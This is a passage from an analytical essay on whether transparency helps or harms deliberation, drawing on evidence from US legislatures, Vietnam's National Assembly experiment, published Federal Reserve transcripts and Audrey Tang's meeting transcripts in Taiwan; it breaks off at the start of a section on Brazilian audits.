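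Party-line votes on amendments increased sharply in the House after it began recording names in the Committee of the Whole. But as Roll Call's *Is Negotiating Political Agreement a Lost Art?* points out, the Senate polarised over the same period, which the change in House procedure cannot explain. Researchers also can't compare party loyalty on amendments before and after 1971, because the earlier votes have no names attached.

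American states allow a better comparison, because their legislatures adopted open-meeting laws at different times and many later exempted themselves. *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (Harden and Kirkland, 2020) uses these differences in timing to estimate the laws' effects on the number of bills passed, polarisation, partisanship, policy change and late budgets. The estimated effects were close to zero or inconsistent in direction, and were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. This is strong evidence against the claim, made by some legislators to defend their exemptions, that open meetings cause gridlock.

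It is weaker evidence against Binder and Lee, because state legislators who can no longer bargain in closed committee rooms may do so in a party caucus or a leader's office. The law would then have no visible effect on compromise even if public bargaining were harmful.

In their later book, *The Illusion of Accountability*, Kirkland and Harden found that open meetings changed neither how legislators behaved nor citizens' ability to influence them. The laws were associated with a larger number of organised interests, as Lee would expect. According to Notre Dame News' *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry*, surveys from 2012 to 2020 suggest that voters in states with open meetings were more satisfied, but some groups of them were less likely to know which party controlled their lower chamber. These findings concern open meetings and do not show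 that recorded votes are useless to voters, who can learn from a roll call without attending a committee.

### The experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports a rare study in which researchers chose at random which politicians the public got to watch. It took place in Vietnam, a one-party state whose National Assembly then had 493 delegates. Voters elect the delegates, usually from a list with 1.5 to 2 candidates per seat, but bodies controlled by the Communist Party decide who may stand. Twice a year, delegates question ministers over two days. The questions can be awkward, and one transport minister resigned after failing to defend his part in a corruption scandal.

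Television showed parts of the sessions and the assembly posted transcripts, but the files ran to two hundred pages or more and had inconsistent titles. The researchers and several assistants needed over a month to work out what each delegate had said. In Heald's terms, this was nominal transparency, and the experiment tried to make transparency effective for only some delegates.

The team left out members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, and randomly chose 144 of the remaining delegates. The other 318 served as a control group. VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, gave each of the 144 a web page. From January to May 2010 it introduced them, two a day, with photographs, news and biographies, and interviews with the 59 who agreed to one. When the session began, the newspaper hand-delivered a letter telling each of them about the page. It then posted their speeches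 and questions daily, with a scorecard that showed how many questions criticized the government and how the delegate compared with the most and least active. The newspaper's column on the delegates drew 1.3 million page views before the session started.

On average, the publicity made no detectable difference. The change in the number of questions each delegate asked since the previous session was, on average, 0.02 higher for publicised delegates than for the others, with a standard error of about 0.15. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 0.27 questions to a rise of 0.30. The average delegate asked only 0.37 questions in the session, so the publicity could still have had a substantial effect in either direction.

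The paper's title refers to its results in places with more internet access. The researchers used home and business internet subscriptions per 100 residents to measure how many constituents could easily see the pages. In their fullest model, the effect of publicity on the number of questions a delegate asked is about 0.27 minus 0.18 for each subscription per 100 residents. The effect is almost zero in an average province, which had about 1.3 subscriptions per 100 residents. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had around eight, publicised delegates asked over one question fewer than the model would predict without publicity, and the critical share of their questions fell by about 12 percentage points.

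The same delegates spoke slightly more in debates on bills, where they could show effort without embarrassing a minister. Malesky and colleagues interpret this pattern as a conformity effect.

James Anderson of the World Bank disputed that reading in *Sunshine works* (2013). He calculated that the model predicts a positive, though not statistically significant, effect of publicity in the provinces that more than 80 per cent of delegates represent. The formula supports this, since the predicted effect on questions turns negative only above about 1.5 subscriptions per 100 residents. The striking figures therefore depend heavily on a few highly connected places. A fall of more than one question is also about three times what the average delegate asked in the whole session, so a few unusually active delegates may account for much of it.

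Internet access was not random either. The researchers adjusted for income, population and whether a province was one of the five main cities, but they conceded that leaders of the best-connected provinces, who tend to have the best prospects of promotion, might have kept their delegates quiet to protect those prospects. When the researchers compared the session with the average of the previous five, instead of only the last one, the link between internet access and fewer questions was about a third as strong. The evidence for self-censorship in the big cities is suggestive, but much weaker than readers might expect from the random selection of delegates.

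### Who punished the delegates

The researchers also followed the delegates into the 2011 election. The authorities renominated about 36 per cent of all delegates, and were 9.5 percentage points less likely to renominate those whom VietnamNet had publicised. This result does not depend on internet access, so part of Anderson's criticism does not apply to it. But it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard. The publicised delegates had also won slightly smaller shares of the vote in 2007, although the researchers say that their conclusions held after they adjusted for such differences.

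Publicised delegates who did stand again were 4.6 points less likely to win, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Voters in their districts were no more likely to turn out, spoil their ballots or express confidence in the assembly. The researchers concluded that party officials had imposed the penalty. They found further signs of this in officials' placement of candidates. Each question a publicised delegate had asked raised the chance of being placed in one of the hardest districts by about three points, while delegates in the control group who asked questions got slightly easier districts.

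The evidence that officials punished criticism in particular is weak. The drop in renomination was no larger for publicised delegates who had asked more questions. Delegates also chose whether to keep asking questions, so those who did may have differed from their quieter colleagues in other ways. Perhaps officials disliked independent publicity of any kind.

### From party leaders to voters

A US senator who embarrasses a cabinet secretary on television may win votes and donations for it. The Vietnamese result is therefore a poor guide to whether publicity would make democratic legislators less critical of the government. An experiment in Uganda, which holds competitive elections, suggests the opposite effect. Malesky and colleagues cite a pilot analysis by Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein, in which members of parliament given public scorecards were 50 per cent more likely to take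 part in later sessions.

The more general idea that politicians adjust to whoever can end their careers should apply more readily to other countries. In many democracies party leaders draw up the list of candidates and voters cannot change the order, so a member who publicly defies the party runs a risk similar to a Vietnamese delegate's. American party leaders have less control over nominations, but primary voters and well-funded groups can punish a member for conceding too much. Publicity in the United States should therefore make members conform to their party's supporters rather than to the government, which is roughly what Lee's interviewees describe. This is an inference that the Vietnamese data cannot confirm.

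The experiment also provides little evidence about whether negotiators need privacy. VietnamNet publicised sessions that were already partly televised, in which delegates questioned ministers rather than negotiated. The researchers note that some delegates may have moved their criticism to private conversations, which the study could not observe.

A later experiment in the same assembly, reported in *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?* (Malesky, Todd and Tran 2022), complicates the contrast between party and voters. Delegates privately received information about what local citizens or firms thought of changes to the labour code in 2019. Some were also reminded of the coming election, and others of a party decree telling them to reflect citizens' views. Delegates who received citizens' opinions together with the election reminder were 15 percentage points more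 likely to speak on the floor or in closed caucuses. The reminder of the party decree had almost no effect.

Elections therefore mattered to these delegates even though the party could not lose. The effect was several times larger among delegates in safe seats than among those facing real competition, so fear of defeat does not seem to be the main reason. The researchers tentatively suggest that delegates wanted a landslide because party leaders consider the size of the vote when deciding whom to promote.

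## The US central bank and the publication of its transcripts

The published transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, give researchers a rare chance to compare what the same people said when they believed they were speaking privately with what they said once they expected publication. For seventeen years, the committee's staff kept near-verbatim transcripts of meetings that most members thought had left no such record. The committee has since published these transcripts.

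The committee consists of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), who work in Washington, and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one meeting. They normally meet eight times a year.

### A record that members thought nobody kept

The committee used to publish a detailed account of each meeting after five years. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016) reports that a law student named David Merrill sued in 1975 to see the accounts sooner, and two courts ruled in his favour. The committee stopped releasing detailed accounts in 1976 (The Texas Observer, 1994). But the staff were also taping the meetings to help them write short minutes. They typed up the tapes, recorded over them and filed the typescripts, so this only looks like a case of empty archives, in which the threat of earlier disclosure ends the record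 altogether.

In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Banking Committee, pressed for videotapes of the meetings to be released in as little as 60 days. He was also angry about apparent leaks, since newspapers were printing accurate reports of interest-rate decisions weeks before the Fed announced them. On 15 October, while preparing for one of his hearings, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee learned in a conference call that the typescripts existed. Four members had found out earlier that year, and Todd thinks some governors had probably known for years.

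Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, was at first evasive when Gonzalez's committee asked about records. HuffPost's *The Seventeen Year Lie* accuses Greenspan and other officials of misleading Congress. As pressure grew, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. From November 1993, members could assume the public would eventually read whatever they said, although the Fed did not formally extend the policy to future meetings until February 1995.

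Greenspan had warned Congress against this, essentially predicting a conformity effect. He said the committee could not work well if members feared the release of "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions", and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The Fed chose the five-year delay partly for legal reasons. Several members thought three years would be enough. Greenspan and others preferred five because they believed it was the longest delay the Justice Department would support if someone requested the transcripts under the Freedom of Information Act. The Fed releases a whole calendar year at once, so the public waits up to six years for some transcripts. The transcripts for 2008, the worst year of the financial crisis, came out in February 2014.

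### Seeing the choice and seeing the result

Economists often assume that an employer who sees more of an employee's work will get better work. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) finds an exception for experts who want to look competent. It distinguishes between seeing an expert's action and seeing its consequence.

Suppose an expert must recommend option A or option B, and A is the right choice 70 per cent of the time. Half of all experts always read the evidence correctly. The rest read it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and no expert knows which group they are in. Experts therefore read the evidence correctly 90 per cent of the time on average.

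Out of 100 such cases, B is right in 30, and the evidence appears to favour B in 27 of them. A is right in the other 70, but the evidence appears to favour B in seven of them. So when an expert sees evidence for B, B is right in 27 cases out of 34, or about 79 per cent, and the expert should clearly recommend B.

Now suppose the client sees only the recommendation and assumes that experts follow the evidence. Top experts handle 50 of the 100 cases and recommend A in 35 and B in 15. All experts together recommend A in 66 and B in 34. After hearing A, the client therefore puts the chance of having hired a top expert at 35 in 66, or 53 per cent. After hearing B, the client puts it at 15 in 34, or 44 per cent. An expert who cares mainly about reputation will recommend A whatever the evidence shows. If all experts do this, their advice is right 70 per cent of the time instead of 90, and the client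 learns nothing about which experts are good.

The problem disappears when the client sees the outcome. Top experts are never wrong, so the client knows after a wrong recommendation that the expert is not one of them. A right recommendation raises the chance that the expert is a top one to 50 in 90, or 56 per cent. An expert with evidence for B now has a 79 per cent chance of earning the higher rating by recommending B and only a 21 per cent chance by recommending A.

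Seeing the outcome does not always solve the problem, however. In Prat's own example, two states of the world, which we can call recession and growth, are equally likely. A top forecaster always spots a coming recession but, when growth is coming, can only guess between the two. A poor forecaster always guesses. If a recession comes, anyone who failed to predict it is exposed as a poor forecaster. If growth comes, a false alarm does not hurt a forecaster's reputation, because top forecasters raise false alarms as often as poor ones. Everyone therefore predicts recession and is right half the time. If the client could see only whether the forecast was right, and not what it was, forecasters would follow their evidence and be right five times in eight.

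Prat also shows that an employer can more safely observe an employee's actions if the consequences are easy to see. This supports delaying publication until the outcomes are known. Someone who reads a Fed transcript five years after the meeting usually knows what happened to inflation and employment, and can judge a lone dissenter by whether the dissenter turned out to be right.

### Less disagreement with Greenspan

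Formal votes are a poor guide to what committee members thought, because members often objected to Greenspan's proposal and then voted for it. Ellen Meade (2005) therefore read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed. She then worked with David Stasavage, the political scientist who had modelled why negotiators posture in public. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), they asked whether members became less willing to disagree once they expected the transcripts to be published.

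Members were less likely to challenge Greenspan after 1993, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The Fed had always published votes, so the release of transcripts should not have affected them, and Meade and Stasavage's model showed no effect. It did show that members became less likely to object aloud and then vote in favour, as one would expect if they now wanted their words to match their votes.

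The raw counts are harder to interpret. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses Meade's data to compare the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 with the 32 from 1994 to 1997. Among voting members, spoken objections fell from 48 to 27, but votes against the chairman fell more steeply, from 35 to 13. Something other than the transcripts must have reduced dissenting votes, and it may have reduced spoken objections too. Meade and Stasavage's adjustments correct for this only if they account for that other cause.

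### Better prepared and less willing to argue

A fall in dissent is evidence about conformity but reveals little about discipline. To look for both, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) examines almost everything members said in the two main parts of each meeting. Members first describe the state of the economy, using material they have spent weeks preparing. Greenspan spoke little during this part. He then opened the policy discussion with his own proposal, and the others had to respond. Extra preparation should therefore show up most clearly in the economic discussion, and conformity in the policy discussion.

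The researchers compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, covering 1989 to 1997. They focused on the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light, so that new appointments would not distort the results. President Clinton was appointing more academic economists in those years, and they might have spoken more technically whatever the rules.

The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used topic modelling to study content. The algorithm looks for groups of words that tend to occur together, without a researcher listing them beforehand. It treats each group as a topic and each speech as a mixture of topics. If topic k makes up a share θₖ of a speech, and a certain word occurs in that topic with probability βₖ, the probability of that word at any point in the speech is the sum of θₖβₖ over all topics. The researchers chose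 40 topics, including recognisable ones such as inflation and trade. They then used Meade's records to find the topics that tended to accompany disagreement with Greenspan.

On average, members spoke for longer after 1993 and cited many more numbers. In the policy discussion they also made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions, which suggests that they read prepared remarks more and argued less. But these averages could reflect other changes. The economy was different, and from 1994 the committee's staff lightly edited the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions.

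The researchers therefore compared new members with experienced ones. Someone with thirty years at the Fed already has a reputation, while a newcomer has more to gain or lose from each meeting. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once remarked that young presidents with a family to feed opposed the governors less strongly. If concern for reputation explains the changes, newcomers should have changed most. The equation is

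yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + ηEᵢₜ + φ(Tₜ × Eᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here, y is a feature of what member i said at meeting t, such as how many numbers they cited, and E is the member's years of experience at the Fed. T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 afterwards. The term α allows for each member's habits, δ for anything affecting the whole meeting, such as a recession, and ε for chance. The researchers wanted to estimate φ, which measures how the effect of an extra year's experience changed when members began to expect publication.

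The table gives their main results as percentages of the average before the change. The last two columns show how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. "Unclear" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

| | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Newcomers against veterans, economic discussion | Newcomers against veterans, policy discussion |
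|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% | unclear | unclear |
| Statements | unclear | −15.7% | unclear | −33.7% |
| Questions | unclear | −29.4% | unclear | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% | +48.1% | +77.8% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers also spent more time on data and raised topics their colleagues were not covering, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they kept to fewer topics, and their choice of topics suggests that they were less inclined to disagree with Greenspan.

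As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, and found almost no significant effects. Less reassuringly, the imaginary change produced a 47.5 per cent gap between newcomers and veterans in how many numbers they cited during the economic discussion, almost the same as the real one, although this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The time spent on data topics is better evidence of discipline, because newcomers' share rose by 24 per cent relative to veterans after the real change, while the estimate for the imaginary one was negative.

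The evidence on dissent also depends on the method. When the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's simpler measure of spoken disagreement in their own equation, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

### Which effect was stronger

A member's remarks should become more informative with more preparation and less informative with more conformity. Hansen and colleagues reasoned that if preparation had the stronger effect, other members would take up more of what newcomers said. They measured how closely the topics a member raised matched what others talked about later in the same meeting or at the next one. They gave extra weight to influence over people who were themselves influential, much as Google's original algorithm gave extra weight to links from highly ranked web pages.

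Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans by this measure. Their influence on Greenspan's remarks at the following meeting rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent, depending on how the researchers calculated similarity. The researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity, and probably more, but did not claim that interest-rate decisions had improved.

Matching topics are weak evidence of influence, however. A newcomer who sticks to subjects that Greenspan likes will tend to match what Greenspan says next time, so conformity could also raise the score. The comparison within a single meeting is less open to this objection, because it starts with the economic discussion, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues. In that comparison, their influence on the whole committee also rose, by between 1.8 and 6.7 per cent, but on two of the three measures the rise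 in their influence on Greenspan could easily have been due to chance. It is plausible that discipline outweighed conformity, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that both effects exist.

### Conversations before the meeting

Greenspan had also told Congress that publication would encourage one-to-one talks beforehand, and that members would then use the meeting to announce positions they had already agreed. Swank and colleagues argue that this happened. They rely mainly on Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who wrote that Greenspan visited governors before meetings to explain his view of the economy and the policy he was leaning towards. Greenspan later did this at a board meeting the day before, and Meyer described the discussion there as "a much truer give-and-take" than the committee meeting. The regional presidents were not part of these discussions.

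The drop in dissent fits this account. Spoken objections by voting governors fell from 17 to 5, while those by voting presidents fell only from 31 to 22. Governors had more chances than presidents to settle their differences in Washington beforehand. But Meyer joined the board nearly three years after the transcripts came to light, so his memoir cannot show that publication caused the private talks, and a chairman has good reasons to count votes before any meeting, whether or not its transcript will be published.

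Hansen and colleagues doubt that private talks explain their results. The committee broadly follows the Sunshine Act's principles, though the act does not bind it, and the full committee does not meet informally before its meetings. When the researchers excluded every governor except Greenspan, the differences between newcomers and veterans grew. Preliminary talks among governors therefore cannot account for those differences, though they may still have taken some debate off the record.

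### Did the committee make more mistakes?

Fewer objections and more statistics do not show whether the committee chose better interest rates. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to estimate this from 5,570 recommendations that members made between 1970 and 2008. In its model, the economy at each meeting needs either higher or lower interest rates. Each member has imperfect information and may lean towards one side, but also wants outsiders to see them as an unbiased expert. The paper estimates how much members cared about their reputations, then calculates how often they would have given the right advice under secrecy and under openness.

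Openness did better than secrecy in recessions but worse in booms. Overall, openness led to more correct recommendations, if one counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone who fears inflation much more than unemployment might reasonably prefer secrecy.

The improvement came mainly from members restraining their biases. Those who usually favoured high rates became more willing to recommend low ones, and those who usually favoured low rates became more willing to recommend high ones, because a predictable bias would have made them look less expert. This form of discipline differs from the extra preparation that Hansen and colleagues describe. Iaryczower and colleagues left preparation out of their model because members have large staffs to gather information for them.

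They also found that, in the model, concern for reputation made governors agree with the chairman more often after the change and presidents less often. Presidents also paid more attention to their own regions. After 1993, the typical president recommended a rate 0.14 percentage points above the one the committee adopted when local unemployment was far below the national average, and 0.14 points below it when local unemployment was far above. In the model, this made presidents' advice less accurate for the country as a whole. This resembles the posturing of the negotiators in Stasavage's model.

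The study comes closer than the others to answering the question that matters most, but it uses "correct" in a limited sense. The researchers inferred what the economy needed from forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations, not from how decisions turned out, so a mistake that nearly everyone made could count as correct. The results are good evidence that openness can reduce individual bias, but much weaker evidence that it led to better interest rates. They also cannot show whether the committee would have avoided the errors its members shared.

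### Warsh's review and the Fed in 2026

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, to review how its interest-rate committee kept and published records. The committee's members usually debated freely on the first day of each meeting and read prepared statements on the second. Warsh recommended publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and keeping the first day private. The Bank adopted this plan.

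Hansen and colleagues approve of the arrangement because it publicises the part of the meeting where publicity encourages preparation, but not the part where publicity discourages argument. Warsh had been sceptical of an early version of their study, suggesting that inexperience would matter only in a member's first six months. Hansen and colleagues tested this by leaving out each member's first few meetings. The results became somewhat weaker but mostly held.

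The plan has a drawback that their measures do not capture. Members have made up their minds by the time they read out their statements, so the transcript reveals more about their rationale than about the process that led to it. A historian cannot tell from the published transcript whether someone raised a risk on the first day and then dropped it.

Delaying publication involves a similar trade-off. It allows time for consequences to appear and keeps sensitive remarks away from financial markets, which Gonzalez's proposal to release videotapes after 60 days would not have done. But it also postpones accountability. A regional president's renewable five-year term can end before any transcript from it is published. A much longer delay would protect candour better, but members would have less reason to prepare if their remarks might not be read until after they retired. The studies of the 1993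 change compare a five-year delay with expected secrecy, so they do not show whether two years or eight would work better.

Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026, and the Fed has since cut back its communication. Whether this reduces the openness that these studies examined depends on what the Fed cuts. Investors use statements, forecasts and press conferences to predict interest rates, while transcripts record how the committee reached its decisions. These two kinds of openness are easy to confuse because they developed at about the same time. Money and Banking's *FOMC Communication* dates the first immediate announcement of a policy change to 4 February 1994, three months after the committee agreed to release its old transcripts.

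A central bank can sensibly say less about future policy while still publishing transcripts of past meetings. Some officials worry that hints about future rates tie their hands, because markets act on the hints and changing course becomes harder. That is a reason to say less about the future, but it doesn't justify withholding a five-year-old transcript. Similarly, there is evidence that publishing transcripts made members prepare harder, but it doesn't show that the Fed should hold more press conferences.

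If the Fed cuts guidance and explains less at the time, the public could depend more on the transcripts to judge its decisions. On the present schedule, the Fed will not publish the transcripts of Warsh's first meetings as chair until around the start of 2032.

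## Taiwan's digital minister and the published meeting

Audrey Tang became Taiwan's digital minister in October 2016. She aimed to publish what was said in her meetings in about two weeks, while the Federal Reserve waits at least five years to publish what its committee members said. Tang was a programmer and an early contributor to g0v, a Taiwanese movement that uses software to open up government. She joined the cabinet on three conditions, one of which she called radical transparency. In an interview on SayIt (2018), the website that holds her transcripts, she described the conditions as a general agreement and "not a contract".

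Tang was a minister without portfolio until 2022, which meant she could bring ministries together but did not run one. She then headed the new Ministry of Digital Affairs until 2024.

### What Tang published

PDIS, Tang's first office, set rules for her visitors in its *Principles for Handling Official Visits to Digital Minister, Audrey Tang*. The rules applied to anyone whose visit might involve their own interests or someone else's. Staff recorded the whole visit and had to publish a sound recording, a video or a full transcript. If the visitor objected, the meeting ended at once.

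The rules exempted civil servants, elected politicians and foreign diplomats. A later version, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Principles for Handling Official Visits to Digital Minister, Audrey Tang*, covered visitors of any kind, including journalists, but kept similar exemptions. The exemption for politicians leaves a gap, since a legislator can argue a company's case to a minister as easily as a lobbyist can.

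Under the ministry's rules, visitors had at least ten days to correct a draft transcript and delete anything the law made confidential. In practice, they could delete more. In a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told a guest to "remove any bits that you consider sensitive, including your questions". Notes from Foresight Institute's seminar *Tools for Openness* mention a meeting with Microsoft whose transcript needed extensive editing before the company's representatives were satisfied. Tang held back transcripts of press interviews until the journalist had published.

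Tang also published records of internal meetings she chaired that led to a decision. Participants had ten working days to edit what they had said. For example, SayIt's *開放政府聯絡人第五次協作會議* (2017) records a meeting of officials on 28 April 2017 and gives 15 May as its publication date. When the host of the Foresight seminar raised the idea of releasing government records after 20 years, Tang replied that companies move at the speed of the internet and that a much slower government would make itself irrelevant. But two weeks is rarely long enough to show whether a decision was right, and allowing time for that is the main advantage of the Fed's delay.

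Sometime between 2019 and 2022, Tang said that she had talked with 4,700 people in more than 1,000 meetings, and that the transcripts contained 200,000 "speeches". On SayIt, a speech is one turn in a conversation, so the meetings averaged at most 200 turns each. The task force for Taiwan's first open government plan also put its transcripts on the site, according to the *Taiwan Initial Results Report* (2022), an independent review of the plan.

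Taiwan's information law required almost none of this. Under the text on RTI Rating, an agency must publish records of its meetings only if a group of independent members runs it, and those records need to include only the gist of the motions, the resolutions and a list of who attended. ARTICLE 19's *Constitutional Framework* explains that officials can withhold preparatory documents until they reach a final decision, unless an overriding public interest justifies releasing them.

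Tang relied on that exception to publish drafting-stage material from every meeting she chaired, although the law requires officials to justify early release. She went further than Sweden, where officials can usually keep unsent drafts private. Tang said that in one case about military service and tax breaks, officials from all the ministries involved agreed to publish transcripts of their internal meetings before the government had settled on a direction.

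Citizens who went to court to get documents from less willing officials usually lost. Winkler Partners' *Freedom of government information in Taiwan* reports that only three of the 41 plaintiffs whose cases reached the Supreme Administrative Court between late 2005 and 2010 won.

### A lobbyist on the record

Tang argues that people tend to ask a minister for private benefits when they talk privately, but make arguments about the public good when they know that others will read them. One example she has cited is David Plouffe, a former adviser to President Obama who lobbied for Uber and talked to her about environmental sustainability.

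Uber was in trouble in Taiwan at the time because many of its drivers had no professional licence. Plouffe visited Tang on 4 November 2016. He had asked for a closed-door meeting but agreed to let Tang record it so that the ministries responsible for the policy could learn what he said. The transcript on SayIt (2016) begins with a doorbell and has 120 entries.

Plouffe did appeal to the public good, saying that ride-sharing would reduce congestion and emissions and that it let teachers and retired people earn a little extra money. But he was also open about what Uber wanted. He objected to making part-time drivers get a professional licence and to a proposed fine that he put at nearly US$1 million.

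Tang pressed Plouffe on why the licence was a burden when it took about four hours and cost less than US$100. He replied that written exams and visits to government offices put off people who only wanted to drive for a few weeks. He said Uber had evidence for this but gave no figures. Readers of the exchange can see that he did not really answer the question.

A full transcript can also protect a lobbyist from being quoted unfairly. Plouffe said that "no one regulates us in the entire world", which would be damaging if quoted alone. In context, he seems to have meant that nobody regulates Uber as a taxi company, and he soon added that many countries do regulate it.

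It is much less clear that the recording changed what Plouffe said. In a speech in Taipei that morning, Focus Taiwan reported, he said that Uber wanted to help cities develop better transport and create a new market rather than compete. So he made much the same case to Tang that he was already making in public. The recording may have kept him to that case, or he might have said the same in private.

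Reading more of the transcripts would not settle the question, because visitors could edit them. A lobbyist who made a purely selfish argument could take it out before anyone else saw it. The published record will therefore tend to support Tang's claim whether or not it is true.

Uber could also meet other officials, who were not covered by Tang's rules. Two weeks later it published an open letter to the president, *致台灣總統蔡英文的公開信* (2016), which mentions meetings with officials from the transport, finance and economics ministries, among others. Tang had told Plouffe that she was only a channel to the ministries that made the policy. The letter also suggests that Plouffe had achieved little. Legislators from the ruling party had proposed raising the fine for drivers from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, and the highway authority had asked app stores to remove Uber's app.

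The conversation proved useful again in April 2019, when Tang discussed new rules on taxis and rental cars with another Uber visitor. The transcript, SayIt's *Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019), shows her returning to what Plouffe had said about the driving exam. She might have remembered his remarks anyway, but her visitor could check them against the published record.

### Credit for civil servants

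Tang also claims that publishing meeting transcripts helps civil servants. She told reporters that ministers usually take the credit when things go well and blame their staff when they don't. With a transcript, everyone can see which official had the idea, and Tang promised to take the blame for failures herself. Inquirer's *Digital minister ensures ‘radical transparency’ in Taiwan* quotes her as saying this made officials "very willing to innovate". According to civictech.africa's *Radical transparency has led to a radical transformation of social expectations*, Tang admitted that civil servants were sceptical at first but said they came to see the benefit of being visible.

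This is Tang's account of how her own staff felt. Her argument also combines the effect of the transcript with the effect of her promise. A transcript shows who had a bad idea as well as who had a good one, so it was the promise that protected officials from blame, and another minister might not make it.

The ministry's transcripts did not always name the speaker. In SayIt's *數位發展部第一次部務會議* (2022), the record of the ministry's first meeting, the chief secretary appears by job title. In SayIt's *數位發展部第十五次部務會議逐字稿* (2023), from fifteen months later, one speaker is labeled only "Secretariat". An outsider could look up the chief secretary's name but would struggle to tell who in the Secretariat deserved credit for an idea.

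Some colleagues may tell a minister less if she publishes nearly everything. Each of the 32 ministries could lend one official to Tang's first office, but in a talk on SayIt she said that she had only 22 and that some ministries had never sent anyone. The defence ministry was one of them, and Tang suspected that it disliked her openness. At the Foresight seminar she declined to answer a question about military technology because, she said, she knew only what was in the news.

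### Who read the transcripts

Tang often says that transcripts show the "why" of policymaking as well as the "what", and readers can learn much about the government's reasons from the Plouffe meeting. Tang told Plouffe that the government had consulted thousands of people through Pol.is, software that maps participants' opinions and finds points on which even opposing groups agree. The resulting rules, passed the month before, borrowed several of Uber's ideas, including driver ratings and higher prices at busy times, but still required a professional licence. Because Tang was defending a decision already made, this part of the transcript is closer to rationale transparency than to process transparency.

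In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' 2023 *Interview with Salzburger Nachrichten*, Tang conceded that ordinary citizens would rarely read a long transcript. She thought the main users were reporters and researchers who wanted to know how a policy had come about. She has also said that investigative journalists like the transcripts because they show who was in the room and where ideas came from.

There is a little evidence of such readers. In SayIt's *中山大學廖達琪來訪* (2017), a visiting political scientist told Tang that they had read her discussions about Uber online. Tang also told the *Inquirer*'s reporter that people emailed her when they thought she had misquoted a regulation. Such emails were a small form of accountability that depended on her willingness to listen.

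### Little to compare it with

Tang's visitors had all agreed to be recorded, and people who disliked the idea could stay away. The Fed, by contrast, left transcripts of meetings that the participants had thought were private.

The closest independent evidence comes from *當政府開放,「後臺」準備好了嗎* (2023), for which Huang and Huang interviewed 21 people working on open government in Taiwan, including some in Tang's office. They asked how agencies had changed internally to cope with demands for open data and public participation, but did not study transcripts.

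One interviewee had long served as a participation officer, an official who helps a ministry respond to public proposals. Once a petition qualified for a response, the officer would hold a planning meeting with the responsible department. The officials then set up a group on the messaging app LINE, where they dealt with later questions. The officer said these planning meetings had been less common in the past.

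This looks like displacement, since officials worked out much of their position in private. But it also fits the discipline effect, because people who expect to face the public have good reason to prepare. Huang and Huang regard the private meetings as useful because they help officials agree on what they can offer. However, most of their interviewees ran the reforms they described, and the researchers warn that this may have influenced their answers.

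### After Tang left

Another of Huang and Huang's interviewees described a city whose acting mayor had introduced participation officers by a simple order. The interviewee said that without a formal rule, such a reform is undone when the leader changes. Tang was more optimistic about national policy, calling open government "a nonpartisan norm" in SayIt's *Anne Sophie Labadie visits* (2020).

Under Tang, the ministry published word-for-word transcripts of its monthly meetings. The last transcript listed in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *新聞參考資料* is from 28 March 2024. On 5 June, Tang's successor, Huang Yen-nan, chaired an 80-minute meeting of the ministry's senior staff. The "public version" of the minutes, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第1次主管會議紀錄* (2024), is three pages long and lists decisions without any discussion. It records that the meeting approved changes to the rules on radio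 frequencies, but not whether anyone objected or why the ministry wanted the changes.

The ministry was still using this format in April 2026, under another minister. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第23次主管會議紀錄* (2026) marks the items for discussion as "omitted" but attaches 13 pages of reports from the ministry's departments. A reader can learn which undersea cables are damaged and when the ministry expects them to be repaired, but not what officials said about them. These meetings have a different name from Tang's and may not be exactly equivalent, but what the ministry publishes has clearly changed.

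Other parts of open government have lasted better. According to the same reports, the ministry had just published a handbook on open-source software as part of its open government commitments. Tang, now an ambassador-at-large, still publishes her own conversations, such as SayIt's *Joint media interview with francophone* (2025). Her archive, which she runs with Bestian Tang, holds roughly 2,000 files, according to SayIt's *Transcript*.

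Tang's successors could end the transcripts without repealing anything. According to a note at the foot of the ministry's rules for visitors, the rules were a working document and "not laws and regulations in nature". The information law does not require a ministry with a single head to publish its meetings.

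## Published audits in Brazil and published contracts in Slovakia

Audrey Tang's transcripts contained only what people were willing to say on the record, and those from her ministry ended when she left. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began sending auditors to towns chosen by lottery and publishing what they found, including frauds that mayors had tried to hide.

### The lottery and the auditors

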